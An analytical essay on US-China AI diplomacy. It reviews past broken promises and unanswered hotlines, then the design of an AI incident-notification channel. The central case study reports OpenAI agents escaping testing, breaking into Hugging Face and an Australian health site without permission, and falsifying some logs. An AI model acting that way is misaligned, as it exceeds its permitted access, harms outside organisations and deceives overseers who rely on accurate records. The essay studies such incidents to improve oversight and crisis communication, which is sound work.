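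The security company FireEye counted more than 60 break-ins by Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so other causes, such as the US indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014, may partly explain it. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. China called the charges fabricated.

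The United States had made the same promise. Beijing often cites leaked documents about American spying on the Chinese company Huawei, but they date from before 2015 and don't show the United States passing secrets to American firms. China probably held back for two or three years and then stopped holding back, though most of the evidence for this is American.

On the same day, Xi said at the White House that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, which China and several neighbours claim. By the end of 2016, satellite images showed anti-aircraft guns on China's artificial islands there, and in 2018 American media reported missiles. Chinese officials reply that the equipment is defensive and that American naval patrols are the real militarization. That is a weak defence of the missiles, but Xi had stated only an intention, and nobody had defined "militarization".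 The United States had promised nothing in return, and an American destroyer sailed close to one of the islands a month after he spoke.

The Lima promise has some of the same weakness because it only affirms a "need" for human control. If American officials want to be able to accuse anyone of breaking it, they should get wording such as "will not" into the next version.

In the treaty cases, violations are more often suspected than proven. In 2023 the State Department said it could not certify that China was complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because of research on drug-based agents and toxins that might have military uses. This was weaker than its finding that Russia was in breach. China denies any violation and points out that the United States finished destroying its stockpile 11 years after its deadline.

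The United States and China have both signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, but neither has ratified it, and it isn't in force. In 2020 the State Department said activity at China's Lop Nur test site raised concerns about whether China was keeping to a "zero yield" standard, which rules out nuclear explosions of any size. It also complained that China had blocked data from monitoring stations. The treaty's organisation said the five stations had stopped sending data in 2018 while it negotiated contracts with their operators, and had resumed in August 2019. China called the American criticism groundless.

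In February 2026 an American official went further and said China had carried out an explosive test on June 22, 2020. The treaty organisation had recorded two tiny seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but said they were too small for it to determine their cause. The accusation might be true, but the United States made it more than five years later, and the world's best monitoring network couldn't confirm it. Governments would have much less evidence if they suspected that a drone had a secret setting.

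In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. China hadn't promised to continue the talks after the first round in November 2023, so this wasn't a broken promise, although people sometimes count it as one. It shows that China will use a safety dialogue to protest about something else. But Xi still made the nuclear promise in Lima four months later, so the suspension was a poor guide to what he would agree to.

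### The American record that Beijing cites

China's oldest complaint is about American arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of 1982, the United States said that it "intends gradually to reduce" these sales, and that they would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity. In 1992 it agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. American officials answer that President Ronald Reagan had always tied the reduction to China's peaceful intentions, but he wrote that condition in an internal memo, not in the communiqué. The dispute resembles the Spratly case with the roles reversed, as each government relies on a reading that the other never accepted.

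The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a better precedent for AI, because the State Department described it as political commitments. China was one of the parties. UN inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, arguing that the deal was too weak and would expire too soon. Iran started to exceed the limits a year later. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that complying with an agreement made with one American president doesn't guarantee that the next will honor it.

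Beijing also cites the American withdrawals from the treaties on missile defence (2002), intermediate-range missiles (2019) and observation flights (2020). China wasn't a party to any of them, and the withdrawals weren't breaches, because each treaty allowed a member to leave after giving notice, which the United States did. But a lawful exit can do nearly as much harm as a breach to a country that has cancelled a weapon in return for a treaty.

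Each government chose which of the other's failures to publicise, so these cases don't give a reliable success rate. Xi was in power during every Chinese case here, which suggests that an American negotiator should worry mainly about what the wording leaves out and how anyone would detect a violation. A Chinese negotiator should worry about the wording too, but also that the next US election might bring in a president who abandons the agreement.

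### Emergency lines that go unanswered

The two countries already have a hotline between their capitals and a telephone link between their defence ministries. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, note that a call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice. Calls on the hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

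In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military dialogues. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a summary of a Hong Kong newspaper's report, says Beijing also suspended the hotline. Karson and Koh write that China never formally suspended the defence link but left it dormant, both then and during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. Under either account, an American officer trying to call would have got no answer.

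The US and Chinese presidents agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore military contacts. Talks on safety at sea, which date from a 1998 agreement, resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two countries have made limited use of the restored communication line.

On November 2 and 3, 2026, US and Chinese officers and officials met in Washington as the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. UA.News calls this the group's first meeting, while the Chinese defence ministry calls it the fourth, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese count fits the record better, since South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* described a 2020 meeting of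 such a group, which agreed on the importance of "timely communication during a crisis". The two sides had made little progress by the 2026 meeting, where they recognised the importance of developing practical ways to communicate.

China has several reasons to leave a call unanswered, and new equipment removes none of them. Silence is an easy way to show anger. In the first hours of a crisis, an officer who picks up may not know what happened, and can't speak for the Communist Party's leaders before they have decided what to say. Some Chinese strategists also argue that a reliable line would make American patrols near China safer, and so encourage more of them.

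Washington might also hesitate to call. CNN reported that in spring 2026 American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report had misidentified its cargo. An analyst had used a chatbot to identify the cargo, then used AI again to write the report in the standard format. Officials discovered the mistake just before the operation, with aircraft and troops ready. If they had discovered it after troops boarded the ship, they would have had to tell Beijing that a chatbot was to blame, and the explanation would have helped only if Beijing believed it.

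In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model an AI dialogue on the maritime talks. They argue that US-China risk dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. That seems right, though China also suspended the maritime talks for 20 months.

### What the AI incident channel still lacks

Bessent first described the channel on September 20, 2026, as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. By November he was describing it as a way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. On November 17, two days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel, what would trigger a warning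 or what should happen afterwards, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. No public account of the Shenzhen meeting has provided these details.

Karson and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical staff in both countries. The State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with AI developers, and China's Foreign Ministry would work with the internet regulator. The State Department already runs the American side of a similar centre for nuclear notifications. But Bessent's Treasury now leads the dialogue, so someone in Washington would have to give up some control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support without capable agencies "produces a channel rather than a process".

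Specialists also disagree about the trigger. Karson and Koh would count an event only if an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property so badly that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission.

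Triolo's threshold would produce far more warnings, including some about trivial events, which would be a nuisance but would keep the staff in practice. The stricter thresholds would probably have excluded the two best-documented cases from 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone at the company intending it.

Governments can only pass on what companies tell them. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, New York will soon require it within about 72 hours, and Chinese rules call for rapid reporting, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Triolo wants national reporting systems in place before the channel opens. Karson and Koh would open it now because mature systems may take too long to develop. Opening it now is better, as long as both governments understand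 that the other may be silent because it doesn't know about an incident.

### Hugging Face as a test case

OpenAI and Hugging Face both published first-hand accounts of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents, so we can reconstruct what each company knew on which day. The table draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
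|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | Unaffected so far | Found that agents had taken over an internal server, took it offline, then resumed testing |
| 11–13 | Agents broke into its systems | Didn't know that agents had reached Hugging Face |
| 16 | Announced an attack by an autonomous agent, running on an unknown model, and said it had told the police | Not yet aware of its own role |
| 17 | Received a query from OpenAI | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
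| 19 | Still investigating | Received an alert about unusual activity, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Confirmed that the evidence matched | Found stolen credentials and realised its agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models had done it.

Suppose the victim had been a company in Shanghai. It would have known about the break-in first, but not who was behind it. The US government would have known nothing. Even if OpenAI had told officials as soon as it made the connection, they couldn't have warned China until July 20, nine days after the break-in began. For most of that time, China would have been investigating what looked like a sophisticated American or criminal attack.

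A channel used only for warnings about a government's own models would therefore have carried nothing when China needed it most. Governments should also be able to use it to ask questions. On July 13 or 14, Chinese officials could have described what they were seeing and asked whether any American developer recognised it. American officials could then have asked a handful of companies to check their logs, and OpenAI might have found the link several days earlier.

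The speed of a response would also depend on how quickly reports of a breach reach people who can act on them. On June 18 another OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government health statistics site. The company noticed in August but didn't tell the agency until September 10, 84 days after the break-in, when it emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency took another five days to tell Australia's cyber security centre. These delays occurred even though the company is American and Australia is an American ally. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

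A useful notice doesn't have to reveal much. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing a few stolen credentials, the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Neither needed to see the other's models or code. Governments could reveal even less by exchanging hashes of the credentials, so that each side would learn only which ones both had found.

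Some details are dangerous to share. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in software that other companies also use. Telling a rival government about such a flaw before the maker has fixed it would give that government a way to attack those companies. A first notice could disclose only that a flaw exists and that its maker is working on it, with the other details shared later.

A first notice will also contain mistakes. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later had to correct its account of how long the intrusion lasted and which outside parties were involved. IAPS, an American research institute, proposes a standard text template for notices between the two governments. The template should have a place for what the sender doesn't yet know, because an unexpected correction can look like a lie.

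### Telling an accident from an attack

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident wasn't a deliberate attack. An apology wouldn't be enough, since a spy agency that attacked on purpose would apologise too. The agents' logs might help, but according to VOA the agents in the Hugging Face case falsified some logs, and a government could also fake them.

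A notice is more convincing if sending it would put an attacker at a disadvantage. Suppose Chinese officials start out thinking an accident and an attack equally likely. After an accident, the American government would apologise 90 percent of the time. After an attack, it would falsely apologise for an accident 70 percent of the time. An apology then raises the chance of an accident from 50 percent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56 percent.

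Suppose instead that the notice lists every stolen credential, so that the victim can cancel them all. An innocent government might send such a list 80 percent of the time and a guilty one only 10 percent, because it would give up the access it had just gained. The chance of an accident rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent. These percentages are invented. A clever attacker could also leave two credentials off the list, but the victim might find those two later, and then nobody would believe the next notice.

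Stopping the activity also helps. OpenAI ended the test on July 20 and stopped all training of the model mainly responsible by July 25. If a government could show that it had made a company stop within hours, the victim would have better reason to believe the government.

None of this works if there are only minutes to decide. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University consider an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. Nobody would have time to compare credentials. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure, and Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. Such rules would at least reduce the number of accidents that governments have to explain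 over a hotline.

Jiang also wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, while Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes often interrupt military contacts. Civilian agencies should handle a case like Hugging Face. Sisson told VOA that word of an incident involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly, and neither a regulator nor a line that needs 48 hours' notice can deliver it that fast.

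### Responding to a proven breach

The chance of detection deters cheating only if the other country responds to what it detects. In the earlier game, a one-in-three chance of getting caught was enough, but only because the other country always responded. If it catches half of all cheating but responds to only half of what it catches, the chance of a response falls to one in four, which is too low to deter cheating. It would have to respond to at least two thirds of the cheating it catches.

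Consultation should come first, because some apparent breaches have innocent explanations. It needs deadlines so that the accused side can't use it to stall. An agreement on drones might give the accused army 10 days to answer a written question and 30 days to produce the sealed recording of an attack. Missing either deadline wouldn't prove guilt, but it would entitle the other side to take the next step without first resolving any dispute over the evidence.

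Threatening to abandon a restraint if the other side does works best when a country would want to carry out the threat. A threat to deploy autonomous drones in response to the other side's is believable, because an army facing such drones would want its own. A threat to automate nuclear launch in response isn't believable, because doing so would mostly endanger the country making the threat. A government would have to respond to a breach of that promise in another way, such as publishing its evidence or cancelling cooperation that the other side values.

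Neither side should suspend the incident channel as a punishment, because misunderstandings are most dangerous during a dispute over a breach. China ended a joint working group on cyber security in 2014 after the United States indicted the five officers, which left the two sides with one less place to discuss hacking. The channel's founding text could say that it stays open whatever else the two governments suspend. China might still close the channel, but doing so would break a specific promise.

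The threat of sanctions has had at least one partial success. In April 2015, Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and shortly before Xi's visit, newspapers reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate, and the agreement on trade secrets followed. The order made the threat credible, and China had a reason to negotiate because it could still avoid the sanctions.

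The second condition is harder to meet today. The United States already restricts the chips that China most wants, and a company that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has no reason to change. Washington would need to reserve a penalty only for breaches of the AI agreement and state what would end it. China has shown that it can apply economic pressure too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that American factories need for powerful magnets.

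A country can credibly threaten to withdraw from an agreement if it can manage without it, but this also makes withdrawal tempting to a government that already wanted to leave. Publishing evidence of the breach first would help other countries judge whether the breach was the real reason for leaving. Arms treaties often require several months' notice so that the other side has time to prepare, but a country could change the software in its military drones on the day it announces its withdrawal. An AI agreement should therefore keep its limits and record-keeping in force until the notice period ends, and let inspectors ask afterwards about attacks made during that period.
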